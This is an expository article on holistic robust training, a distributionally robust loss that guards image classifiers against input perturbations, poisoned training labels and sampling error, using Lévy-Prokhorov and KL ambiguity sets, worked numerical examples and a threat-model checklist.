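# Holistic robust training: one worst-case loss for perturbed inputs, poisoned data and sampling error

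## The learning problem and the terms needed to state it

Holistic robust training is a method for fitting machine-learning models to imperfect data. It is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which means choosing the model whose worst average loss over a set of probability distributions is lowest.

Suppose the developers of an image classifier, a program that names the animal in a photograph, have 10,000 labelled photographs. These are a tiny part of all the photographs the program could receive, and perhaps 500 of the labels are wrong. Once the program is in use, the incoming pictures differ slightly from clean ones, because a lens blurs them or somebody edits them on purpose. Even a very small edit can make the program name the wrong animal. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of two pictures of a panda that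 look identical to the human eye, though a network names the animal correctly in one and wrongly in the other.

Evasion is a small change to inputs, usually at test time. Poisoning is the arbitrary corruption of a limited fraction of the training points, and statistical error is the difference between a finite sample and the distribution it came from. A holistic robust (HR) loss accounts for all three by taking the highest average loss over a set of distributions that could plausibly produce the test data, given these sources of error. Training then means choosing the model with the lowest HR loss.

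### Training loss and test loss

A data point $z=(x,y)$ is an image $x$ with its label $y$, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The loss $\ell(\theta,z)$ measures how badly the model does on that point. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A model that gives "panda" a probability of 0.9 on a panda picture has a loss of about 0.11, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

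Clean data follow some distribution $D$, which nobody observes. What the developers have is $n$ points $z_1,\dots,z_n$. The empirical distribution $D_n$ gives each of them weight $1/n$, so the average training loss is

$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D_n}[\ell(\theta,Z)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta,z_i).$$

*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) assumes that these $n$ points already include the poisoned ones, which make up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the total. Test points are new draws from $D$, and evasion then shifts each one by some amount within a perturbation set $\mathcal N$. The shifted points have a distribution $D_{\text{test}}$, and the test loss is $L_{\text{test}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{test}}}[\ell(\theta,Z)]$. The developers want a low $L_{\text{test}}$ but can only calculate with $D_n$.

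Ordinary training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, picks the $\theta$ with the smallest $L_{\text{train}}$. That smallest value tends to be too optimistic even when every label is right and nobody touches the test images. Bennouna and colleagues give a short proof. Draw two data sets, A and B, independently from $D$, and train one model on each. The average loss of model B on data set A equals, in expectation, its test loss, because A played no part in training model B. The average loss of model A on data set A cannot be higher than this, since training chose model A to make exactly that quantity as small as possible. Averaging over all draws gives

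$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{test loss of the trained model}\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{training loss of the trained model}\big].$$

In the simplest case, the model is a single number that predicts a measurement, the loss is squared error and the measurements have variance 1. The number that best fits a sample of ten is the sample mean, which has an expected training loss of 0.9 and an expected test loss of 1.1. With a thousand measurements, these losses are 0.999 and 1.001. A large neural network has far more freedom to fit its sample, so the gap between its training and test losses can be much wider.

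The inequality holds on average over data sets, so it can fail for a particular one. Evasion raises the test loss further. The effect of poisoning is harder to predict, because wrong labels can lead training to a bad model but can also raise the training loss of a good one.

### A minimum over models of a maximum over distributions

DRO replaces the average over $D_n$ with a worst case. Choose a set $\mathcal U$ of distributions, the ambiguity set, and solve

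$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal U}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta,Z)].$$

The maximum is the highest average loss a given model can have under any distribution in $\mathcal U$, and the minimum is then taken over models to choose the one for which this value is lowest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Ambiguity sets defined by a mean and a variance are wide, because very different distributions can share both. Later work therefore turned to neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, typically $D_n$, with a radius that the user can adjust.

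The goal is a training loss that is an upper bound on the test loss. If $\mathcal U$ contains $D_{\text{test}}$, then the maximum loss over $\mathcal U$ is at least $L_{\text{test}}(\theta)$ for every $\theta$ simultaneously. The bound needs to cover every $\theta$ because $\theta$ is chosen using the data, so a bound that held only for a model fixed in advance would be of little use. Since $D_n$ is random, a neighbourhood of it can be guaranteed to contain $D_{\text{test}}$ only with high probability.

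Enlarging the set $\mathcal U$ makes the bound easier to guarantee but can make it too loose to be useful. If $\mathcal U=\{D_n\}$, the problem is ordinary training and the bound generally fails. If $\mathcal U$ contains all distributions, the bound always holds, but it equals the largest loss the model incurs at any possible data point and is almost uninformative. A useful set lies between these extremes, and finding one depends on how one measures the distance between distributions.

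### Distances between distributions

Several of these distances are defined using couplings. A coupling of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution $\gamma$ of a pair $(Z,Z')$ in which $Z$ follows $P$ and $Z'$ follows $Q$. Kuhn and colleagues compare a coupling to a plan for reshaping one pile of sand into another, which specifies how much sand goes from each place in the first pile to each place in the second. $\Gamma(P,Q)$ denotes the set of all couplings of $P$ and $Q$, and $d(z,z')$ denotes the distance between two data points.

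The type-1 Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the sand travels under the cheapest plan:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_\gamma[d(Z,Z')].$$

A small $W_1$ allows a few points to move a long way, provided that most hardly move. The type-infinity Wasserstein distance replaces the average with the longest trip:

$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(P,Q)}\operatorname{ess\,sup}_\gamma\, d(Z,Z').$$

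The essential supremum is the maximum, ignoring events of probability zero. For a pile of sand being moved, it is the longest distance any grain travels, whether one grain or half the pile goes that far.

Total variation ignores distance and counts how much has to move at all:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_{B}|P(B)-Q(B)|=\inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(P,Q)}\gamma(Z\neq Z').$$

The supremum is over all events $B$, so TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. It is also the smallest fraction of probability mass that must be moved to turn $P$ into $Q$. Replacing one in ten training photographs therefore changes the empirical distribution by at most 0.1 in total variation, whatever the replacements are.

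The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence involves no transport. For distributions on a finite set of points it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum in general. It is the average, under $P$, of the log-ratio between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to a point. If $P$ puts mass somewhere that $Q$ gives probability zero, the divergence is infinite.

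We can see how the four differ by comparing a sample with three other distributions. The sample is ten photographs with brightness values 1, 2, and so on up to 10, each with weight 0.1. It is the first argument of KL.

| Distribution compared with the sample | $W_1$ | $W_\infty$ | TV | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every brightness value is higher by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | infinite |
| The value 10 becomes 60 | 5 | 50 | 0.1 | infinite |
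| Same ten values, but 1 has probability 0.05 and 10 has 0.15 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.029 |

Total variation reaches its maximum when every point moves slightly, and $W_\infty$ is very large when one photograph moves far. KL is finite only when the points stay in place and their weights change, as typically happens when a sample over-represents some kinds of picture. The HR loss therefore uses a Lévy-Prokhorov (LP) ball, a neighbourhood built from couplings, for points that move, and a KL ball for incorrect weights.

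KL is not symmetric, and the order of its arguments matters here. Suppose that 10% of the animals the classifier will meet are red pandas, and that a sample of 20 photographs happens to contain none. The divergence for the mix of animals is $\log(1/0.9)\approx 0.105$ if the sample is the first argument, but infinite if it is the second, because the true distribution gives red pandas positive probability and the sample gives them zero. A KL ball with the sample as the second argument would therefore exclude the true distribution at any finite radius.

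In the HR loss, the sample-side distribution is the first argument and the candidate test distribution is the second, so test data may include things absent from the sample. Kuhn and colleagues call such a set a likelihood ambiguity set. When there are finitely many possible data points, it consists of the distributions under which the likelihood of the observed sample is at least some chosen level. The red panda example fits this description, since the chance that 20 photographs include no red pandas is $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$, which is also $e^{-20\times 0.105}$.

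### Adversarial training and the PGD attack

Adversarial training is the standard defence against evasion, and the HR loss extends it. For each training point, define the inflated loss

$$\ell^{\mathcal N}(\theta,z)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal N}\ell(\theta,z+\delta),$$

the largest loss that a perturbation within $\mathcal N$ can cause. For images, $\mathcal N$ often contains every change that alters each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ and leaves the label alone. Bennouna and colleagues use $\epsilon=8/255$ in one of their experiments, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Adversarial training minimises the average of $\ell^{\mathcal N}(\theta,z_i)$ over the training data.

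For a neural network nobody can compute that maximum exactly in practice. The usual substitute is the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their training method. It starts from an image $x$, or from a random point near it, and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal N}\Big(x^{t}+\eta\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_x\ell(\theta,(x^{t},y))\Big).$$

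The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel a distance $\eta$ in that direction. If the resulting image is outside the allowed range, the projection $\Pi$ replaces it with the nearest permitted image. After about ten steps, training updates $\theta$ on the altered images as if they were ordinary data.

PGD may not find the worst permitted perturbation, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the inflated loss. Mądry and colleagues provide some evidence of how loose this bound is. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They concede that this does not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. The difficulty remains in current work, and Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*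 that the inner maximisation can only be solved approximately unless the loss is concave in the data, which it generally is not for neural networks.

Adversarial training is a case of DRO. When $\mathcal N$ is a ball of radius $\epsilon$, the average inflated loss equals the worst average loss over all distributions within $W_\infty$ distance $\epsilon$ of $D_n$. Every distribution in that set consists of slightly altered training images in their original proportions. A new photograph of a different panda is far from all of these images, so the set usually does not contain $D_{\text{test}}$, and the worst average loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the loss under $D_{\text{test}}$. This weakness causes robust overfitting, in which the test loss on perturbed images rises while the training loss keeps falling.

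### How three lines of work came together

Different researchers long studied the three problems separately. Work on evasion of neural networks grew rapidly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly perceptible perturbation could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed this to the largely linear behaviour of networks and used a fast one-step attack to produce examples for training. Mądry and colleagues later recast this kind of training as a min-max problem. Poisoning has older roots in robust statistics, where Peter Huber modelled contaminated samples in the 1960s. In machine learning, Bennouna and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Nelson and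 colleagues that changing 1% of the labels could completely fool commercial spam filters. To counter statistical error, practitioners used regularisation and early stopping, and DRO researchers used KL balls. Amine Bennouna and Bart Van Parys brought the three problems together in 2022 with an ambiguity set that combines the KL and LP distances. Their 2023 paper with Ryan Lucas applied that set to neural networks facing evasion and poisoning. A revised version of the 2022 work, *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna, Van Parys and Lucas, 2025), uses the terms "data noise" and "data misspecification" where the neural-network paper uses "evasion" and "poisoning".

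*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) questions the combination. It cites the 2022 paper among approaches that use f-divergences, the family to which KL belongs, and warns that such sets could be counterproductive when the training data are contaminated. This could happen because a worst-case choice of weights favours points with a high loss, and corrupted points often have one. Statistical error under evasion is also still an active subject. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) studies how many data points adversarial training needs and how its measured risk varies from one sample to the next.

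## What each of the three protections is for

The HR loss has one setting for each threat: the perturbation set $\mathcal N$ for evasion, the corruption fraction $\alpha$ for poisoning and the KL radius $r$ for statistical error. How much each threat matters depends on the data. Bennouna and colleagues expect noise to dominate where data are plentiful but imprecise, and statistical error where data are scarce but accurate. Making a setting larger than necessary makes the loss more pessimistic for no benefit.

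### Small changes to any input

Evasion can occur without an attacker. Street noise and background chatter disturb speech recordings, and blur or stray pixels disturb photographs. Bennouna and colleagues point out that such noise is often present in the training data too. Because an attacker looks for the most damaging noise, protection against an attacker also covers accidental noise of the same size, although it will overestimate the harm that accidental noise does.

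More data does not solve this problem. Ten times as many blurred photographs would show more accurately what blurred photographs look like, but nobody can subtract the blur, because its distribution is unknown. At test time, an attacker reacts to the finished model, however many photographs it was trained on.

A set $\mathcal N$ that only limits each pixel's change to $\epsilon$ gives no protection against wrong labels. It also excludes some changes that people would hardly notice. For example, shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can greatly alter the brightness of every pixel along an edge. A much larger $\epsilon$ would cover the shift, but it would also allow changes that make the subject unrecognisable.

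When both the training and the test images are noisy, $\mathcal N$ has to cover the combined noise. Bennouna and colleagues prove a rule for combining two successive changes to a distribution. Suppose the first change shifts each point by an element of $\mathcal N_1$, except for a fraction $\alpha_1$ of points that can go anywhere, and the second does the same with $\mathcal N_2$ and $\alpha_2$. Together they can reach exactly the same distributions as a single change with $\mathcal N_1+\mathcal N_2$ and $\alpha_1+\alpha_2$, where $\mathcal N_1+\mathcal N_2$ contains every sum of one element from each set. If training images are off by up to 2/255 per pixel and test images by up to 8/255, $\mathcal N$ needs a radius of slightly more than 10/255.

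Some noise has no upper limit. If a measuring instrument's errors follow a normal distribution, about 4.6% of its readings are off by more than two standard deviations. Developers who set $\mathcal N$ to two standard deviations have to count those training readings as corrupted and include them in $\alpha$.

### A corrupted minority of training points

Poisoning can result from mistakes in data collection, fake data or an attacker who flips labels. It removes more information than noise does. A photograph of a car labeled "panda" contains no information about pandas, whereas a blurred photograph of a panda still contains some.

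Whether more data helps depends on how the corruption arises. If annotators mislabel 5% of photographs, the share of wrong labels stays at 5% as the data set grows, with 500 among 10,000 photographs and 50,000 among a million. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) note in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* that statistical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, while the effect of corruption typically remains. But if an attacker can insert only 500 fake photographs, their share falls from 5% to 0.05% as the data set grows from 10,000 to a million.

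The fraction $\alpha$ limits how many points can be wrong, but not which ones. The attacker may look at the whole sample before choosing which points to replace. A weaker attacker can only tamper with the source of the data, so that each point has, say, a 5% chance of being fake. With 10,000 points, the number of fakes then averages 500 and exceeds 500 in nearly half of all samples, so $\alpha=0.05$ would often be too low. With $\alpha=0.055$, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 1%.

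The protection against poisoned data assumes that a fraction $\alpha$ of the test points could have the largest possible loss. It does not find or remove the bad points. With $\alpha=0.05$ and a largest possible loss of 10, the HR loss is at least 0.5 plus 95% of the average training loss. Chan and colleagues point out that if the loss has no upper limit, the HR loss is infinite for any positive $\alpha$. Cross-entropy has no upper limit unless the model's probabilities stay above some minimum, so the theory has to assume a bounded loss.

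Robust statistics usually takes the opposite approach and reduces the influence of suspicious points. Chan and colleagues trace the difference to assumptions about the clean data. If the clean data follow a normal distribution, a point far from the rest is probably fake. If they could follow any distribution, the same point might be a rare but genuine observation, and discarding it would be unsafe.

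*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* objects that approaches of this kind treat outliers in the training data as if they were outliers in the test data. Training data is contaminated before anyone chooses a model, at the stage *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) calls "pre-decision", whereas test data changes afterwards. The objection accurately describes the HR loss. Total variation is symmetric, so if corrupting 5% of a clean distribution's mass could have produced $D_n$, then changing 5% of $D_n$'s mass could produce that clean distribution, and vice versa. An upper bound that holds for every possible clean distribution therefore has to cover every distribution that a 5% change to $D_n$ could produce.

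*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* uses stronger assumptions, including bounded covariance of the clean data, to estimate the averages it needs with methods that resist outliers. Its error in estimating the worst-case loss is of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ here means the corrupted fraction. When the test distribution equals the clean one, its problem becomes ordinary outlier-resistant learning, as it should, but the problem defined by the HR loss does not. However, its results cover only linear models with convex losses, so they do not apply to the neural networks for which Bennouna and colleagues use the HR loss.

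### The luck of the draw

One form of statistical error is an unbalanced sample. A population with equal numbers of cats and dogs can easily yield a sample with more cats, and ordinary training will then reduce errors on cats at the expense of dogs. More data gradually removes this problem. For a fixed model, the typical gap between average training loss and average population loss is about $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/n}$, so four times as much data halves it.

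The radius $r$ accounts for this gap. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2021) made the case for using KL in *From data to decisions*. They looked for the least pessimistic estimate of a decision's cost that keeps the probability of underestimating the cost below a chosen level, and proved that the best estimate is the worst case over a KL ball around the empirical distribution. Bennouna and van Parys (2025), in *Learning and decision-making with data*, showed that this result depends on how fast the probability of underestimation has to fall as data accumulate. A KL ball is optimal if the probability has to fall exponentially. For a slower decline, the best method adds a penalty for the variance of the loss, and for a faster one it is classical robust optimisation, which guards against the worst outcome and ignores probabilities.

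The radius $r$ covers the sampling error of independent draws from the right population. Ten thousand frames from 50 videos contain much less information than 10,000 separate photographs, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. An $r$ that suits 10,000 independent points would therefore be too small for the frames. If all the photographs come from one zoo, the sample is biased, and adding more from the same zoo will not correct the bias.

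The KL ball in the HR loss includes distributions that give probability to points nobody has observed, because the candidate test distribution is the second argument of the divergence. Suppose that every training point keeps a share $1-m$ of its weight and the remaining mass $m$ moves to an unobserved point. The divergence is $-\log(1-m)$, so a ball of radius $r$ allows $m=1-e^{-r}$. With $r=0.1$, up to 9.5% of the mass can move to the worst point in the data space. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) identifies the opposite order, with the candidate first, as the one used in earlier work on KL-based DRO. A KL ball is sometimes described as a set of reweighted training points, which is true for that order. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025), for example, says that every distribution in a set of this family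 has to be absolutely continuous with respect to the reference distribution, meaning that it can give no probability to anything the reference rules out.

### A change in the population uses the same budget

The KL ball is meant to account for sampling error. It can also cover a population shift after training if the shift only reweights the data, such as a higher share of outdoor photographs, but the sampling error and the shift then have to fit within the same radius.

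Suppose that a fair coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. This is somewhat unlucky, since 60 or more heads come up only about 3% of the time. The divergence from the sample to the fair coin is

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.5}\approx 0.020.$$

Suppose the coin wears down and later lands heads only 40% of the time. The divergence from the fair coin to the worn one is also about 0.020, but the divergence from the original sample to the worn coin is about 0.081, four times as large. KL grows roughly with the square of the difference in probabilities, and the two differences of ten percentage points add up to twenty. A radius of 0.021 covers either the sampling error or the wear alone, but even doubling it to 0.042 would not cover both.

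Collecting more data shrinks the divergence due to sampling error but not the divergence due to wear. With 10,000 tosses, the share of heads typically differs from one half by only half a percentage point, which gives a divergence of about 0.00005, while the divergence due to wear is still about 0.020. Reducing $r$ as the data set grows is sensible for sampling error, but developers who do this gradually lose any protection they had against a changing population.

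### Why no single distance fits all three threats

The following table compares three changes. The first two start from 20 readings, the integers 1 to 20, each with weight 0.05. For the coin, heads and tails are one unit apart.

| Change | KL | Total variation | Type-1 Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readings rise by 0.01 | infinite | 1 | 0.01 |
| One reading, or 5% of the mass, rises by 10 | infinite | 0.05 | 0.5 |
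| A fair coin gives a 60/40 sample | 0.020 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The type-1 Wasserstein distance is finite in every row, so a large enough ball would cover all three changes. But covering the corrupted reading takes a radius of 0.5, which would also allow every reading to move by 0.5, fifty times the noise in the first row. The distance for the coin also depends on the units. If heads and tails were ten units apart, it would be 1 instead of 0.1, even though the sample would be just as likely.

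Total variation suits the corrupted reading. But it needs a radius of 1 to cover the noise in the first row, and a ball of that size contains every distribution. Covering the coin requires a radius of 0.1, which also lets a tenth of the mass move to the worst point in the data space.

KL divergence works well for sampling error but doesn't protect against perturbed inputs or poisoned data. A single fake training point that the clean population never produces makes the divergence infinite, so no finite radius $r$ can replace $\alpha$, the protection against poisoning.

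The LP ball handles the first two rows with separate limits on how far most points move and how many may move further. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) call the two kinds of movement local and global perturbations in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*. Their local examples are small variations in image texture or sensor readings, and their global example is changes in population demographics. For the readings in the table, a distance of 0.01 and a fraction of 0.05 are enough for both changes, and KL handles the coin.

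A type-1 Wasserstein ball limits the average perturbation across the data, while adversarial training limits the perturbation of each input. With 10,000 photographs and a radius of 0.01, the Wasserstein ball allows every photograph to move by 0.01, a hundred to move by 1, or a single one to move by 100. Adversarial training with the same radius allows only the first of these, so it suits cases where an attacker has to keep every edit invisible. If an instrument is usually accurate but occasionally far off, and its average error is known, the Wasserstein ball is a better fit.

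### What no setting covers

The guarantee of Bennouna and colleagues requires test perturbations to lie strictly inside $\mathcal N$ and the corrupted share of the training data to be strictly below $\alpha$. Otherwise, the HR loss may still exceed the test loss, but this is not guaranteed.

A backdoor attack can be partly inside the limits. An attacker adds a bright square to the corner of some training photographs and labels them "cat". The model learns to associate the square with "cat", and the attacker later adds the square to a photograph of a panda. $\alpha$ covers the altered training photographs if there are few enough of them. However, the square in the test photograph may change some pixels by 200 steps of brightness, and $\mathcal N$ allows only 8. A trigger faint enough to fit within $\mathcal N$ would be covered.

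Even a valid bound applies only to the average loss. If the average test loss is at most 0.5, the average within a group that makes up 1% of the test data can still be as high as 50. A backdoor that an attacker uses on one photograph in a thousand might succeed every time and still barely affect the average.

The three protections also do not cover new classes or new tasks. The KL ball can allow for red pandas that are absent from the sample, as long as "red panda" is among the labels the model can give. If it is not, the model cannot give a correct answer, and the loss defined in training does not apply. That loss also does not apply if the developers later want the program to judge whether an animal is ill. The training labels contain no information about illness, and no choice of $\mathcal N$, $\alpha$ and $r$ can supply it.

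### A checklist for the threat model

A threat model is a written statement of what can go wrong with the data and by how much. Developers should write it before they choose any numbers. These questions cover what the HR loss needs.

1. What inputs and labels are possible? This fixes the data space, and with it the largest possible loss, which matters because both $\alpha$ and $r$ can move mass to the worst point.
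2. What can alter an input slightly, and does it happen in training, in use or both? Give the largest change to a single input and how to measure it, and add the two amounts if both apply.
3. Is there really a limit on each change? If only the average is known, a Wasserstein ball may be a better choice than $\mathcal N$.
4. What share of the training points could be entirely wrong, and what is the evidence? If a check of 200 random labels finds 10 errors, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%.
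5. Does the number of wrong points grow with the data set? Careless annotation usually produces a constant share, while an attacker with limited access may produce a constant number.
6. How many independent observations are there? Count videos, patients or days instead of frames, scans or hours if the latter come in groups.
7. How will the population in use differ from the one that supplied the sample? Record a change in the mix separately from sampling error, since more data will reduce only the latter.
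8. Is a low average loss enough? If some group needs protection of its own, test the model on that group separately.
9. Which known threats fall outside all three settings? For each one, such as a visible backdoor trigger or an unfamiliar species, name the other safeguard that will deal with it, or state that there is none.

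## Combining the three protections into one set of distributions

A completed threat model includes a perturbation set $\mathcal N$, a corruption fraction $\alpha$ and some idea of how large the sampling error could be. Bennouna and Van Parys combine these into a single ambiguity set. They first take an LP ball around the training data to allow for changes to the data points, then take a KL ball around every distribution in the LP ball to allow for sampling error.

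### A cost that ignores small moves

The LP ball uses a transport cost that takes only two values. Moving probability mass costs nothing if the change lies in $\mathcal N$. Otherwise it costs 1 per unit of mass, however far the mass goes. Bennouna and colleagues define the cost of turning $P$ into $Q$ by the cheapest coupling:

$$\mathrm{LP}_{\mathcal N}(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(P,Q)}\gamma(Z'-Z\notin\mathcal N).$$

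$\mathrm{LP}_{\mathcal N}(D_n,Q)$ is the smallest share of the mass that has to move by a displacement outside $\mathcal N$ to turn $D_n$ into $Q$. The LP ball contains every distribution $Q$ with $\mathrm{LP}_{\mathcal N}(D_n,Q)\le\alpha$. The set $\mathcal N$ has to contain zero so that points that stay in place don't count toward this share.

Suppose the readings 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with weight 0.25, become 2, 3, 4 and 5, and $\mathcal N$ allows changes of up to 0.5. One plan raises every reading by 1. It has a cost of 1, because all four moves are too large. Another plan leaves 2, 3 and 4 in place and moves 1 to 5, so its cost is only 0.25. The LP cost is the minimum over all plans, which is 0.25. The type-1 Wasserstein distance treats the two plans as equal, since both move the mass by an average of 1. The LP cost is lower for a few long moves than for many moderate ones, which makes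 sense if most data points are nearly right and a few are completely wrong.

### Three older balls as special cases

With $\alpha=0$, no mass may leave $\mathcal N$. If $\mathcal N$ is a ball of radius $\epsilon$, the LP ball then contains exactly the distributions within type-infinity Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of $D_n$. This is the ambiguity set of adversarial training.

With $\mathcal N=\{0\}$, any move costs 1. The LP cost is then the smallest share of the mass that has to move, which is the total variation distance, so the LP ball is a total variation ball of radius $\alpha$.

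If $\mathcal N$ is a ball of radius $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ also equals $\epsilon$, the result is the classical Lévy-Prokhorov ball. The usual definition of the classical distance does not mention couplings. It is the smallest $\epsilon$ for which

$$Q(B)\le P(B_\epsilon)+\epsilon\quad\text{for every event }B,$$

where $B_\epsilon$ contains all points within $\epsilon$ of $B$. Kuhn and colleagues give a proof that the two definitions agree, a result that goes back to Strassen in 1965. One direction is easy to see. If $Q$ gives an event a probability of 0.3, and $P$ gives only 0.2 to all the points within $\epsilon$ of it, then at least 0.1 of the mass has to travel further than $\epsilon$. The harder direction is that the largest such shortfall, over all events, is also enough. The coupling version makes it obvious that the distance from $P$ to $Q$ equals the distance from $Q$ to $P$, which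 the version with events hides.

The classical distance uses one number both as a distance and as a probability, so it depends on the units. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, allowing perturbations of $\epsilon=8/255$ also allows about 3.1% of the points to be corrupted. On a scale from 0 to 255, the same perturbation gives $\epsilon=8$. Since no probability exceeds 1, the ball then contains every distribution. Separate values for $\mathcal N$ and $\alpha$ avoid this. Aolaritei and colleagues likewise recover the total variation and type-infinity Wasserstein balls by setting one of their two parameters to zero.

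### Every clean distribution that could explain the data

Theorem 2.1 of the 2022 paper shows that the LP ball contains exactly the clean distributions that could have produced the corrupted data.

The theorem assumes the following model of corruption. A clean point $Z$ has distribution $P$, and what somebody observes is

$$Z^{\text{obs}}=\begin{cases}Z+\nu & \text{if } C=0,\\ Z_0 & \text{if } C=1.\end{cases}$$

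Here the noise $\nu$ always lies in $\mathcal N$, $Z_0$ can be anything, and $C=1$ has a probability below $\alpha$. Bennouna and colleagues allow any dependence between these variables. An attacker can look at $Z$ before deciding whether to corrupt it and what to put in its place. Given the distribution $P^{\text{obs}}$ of the observed points, the theorem identifies the possible clean distributions as exactly those with $\mathrm{LP}_{\mathcal N}(P^{\text{obs}},P)<\alpha$. (This takes $\mathcal N$ to be symmetric, as norm balls are.)

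The first half of the proof shows that every possible clean distribution is in the set. Pairing each observed point with the clean point it came from gives a coupling. The difference between the two points can fall outside $\mathcal N$ only if $C=1$, which happens with probability below $\alpha$, so the LP cost is also below $\alpha$.

For the other half, we start with any $P$ in the set and construct an attack that explains the observations. Because the LP cost is below $\alpha$, some coupling of $P^{\text{obs}}$ and $P$ moves less than $\alpha$ of the mass outside $\mathcal N$. If two points paired by the coupling are close enough, we treat their difference as noise; if they are too far apart, we set $C=1$ and treat the observed point as a fake. This attack stays within the limits and produces $P^{\text{obs}}$.

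For example, suppose that 80% of a thermometer's readings are 20 degrees and 20% are 30 degrees. Noise is at most half a degree, and fewer than 5% of the readings are fake. The true temperature could have been within half a degree of 20 for 84% of the time and within half a degree of 30 for the other 16%, because an attacker could have changed 4% of the readings from 20 to 30. A split of 86% and 14% is impossible, because 6% of the readings would have to be fake. The true temperature could also have been 1,000 degrees for 4% of the time, even though the data contain no such reading, if the attacker replaced those measurements.

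Someone who knows that 1,000 degrees is physically impossible can rule it out by restricting the data space. Without that knowledge, removing any distribution from the set would be a mistake in some scenario the threat model allows. Bennouna and colleagues use this to show that no valid upper bound on the clean loss can be lower than the worst average loss over the LP ball. The bound must hold for every corruption within the limits, and each distribution in the ball corresponds to one of them.

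The ball in the loss includes distributions with an LP cost of exactly $\alpha$, whereas the theorem uses a strict inequality. For positive $\alpha$, this does not change the worst average loss, because that loss is continuous in $\alpha$.

### Adding the sampling error

So far there has been no sampling error. The full ambiguity set adds a second step:

$$\mathcal U_{\mathcal N,\alpha,r}(D_n)=\{Q:\ \text{some } D' \text{ has } \mathrm{LP}_{\mathcal N}(D_n,D')\le\alpha \text{ and } \mathrm{KL}(D',Q)\le r\}.$$

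A test distribution $Q$ belongs to the set if some intermediate distribution $D'$, which need not be known, is close to the training data in the LP sense and close to $Q$ in the KL sense. The set is therefore the union of all KL balls of radius $r$ whose centres lie in the LP ball around $D_n$. The intersection of an LP ball and a KL ball around $D_n$ would not work, because the test data differ from the training data through both kinds of change.

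Setting some of the parameters to zero gives simpler losses, several of which existed before the HR loss. Bennouna and colleagues list these cases.

| Setting | What the worst case covers |
|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$, $r=0$ | Perturbed training points, as in adversarial training |
| $\mathcal N=\{0\}$, $r=0$ | A total variation ball around $D_n$ |
| $\mathcal N=\{0\}$, $\alpha=0$ | A KL ball around $D_n$ |
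| $r=0$ | An LP ball around $D_n$ |
| $\alpha=0$ | A KL ball around $D_n$, with the inflated loss in place of the ordinary loss |
| $\mathcal N=\{0\}$ | KL balls around every member of a total variation ball |

The two steps can reinforce each other. Take $\alpha=0.05$ and $r=0.1$, and suppose that no training point is near the point with the largest possible loss. The LP step alone can move 5% of the mass to that point, and the KL step alone can move 9.5% there. Together they can move about 20.6%, well above the sum of 14.5%. The LP step first puts 5% of the mass on the worst point, and the KL step then raises this share until

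$$0.05\log\frac{0.05}{m}+0.95\log\frac{0.95}{1-m}=0.1,$$

which gives $m\approx0.206$. Raising a share from zero uses up the KL radius roughly in proportion to the increase. If the share is already positive, the first small increases use up much less, because the divergence grows with the square of the increase.

This matters when choosing the parameters. If a model's largest possible loss is 10, its HR loss is at least 2.06 with these settings, even if it fits every training point perfectly. Testing $\alpha$ and $r$ separately would have given minimums of only 0.5 and 0.95, respectively.

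### From the training data to the test data

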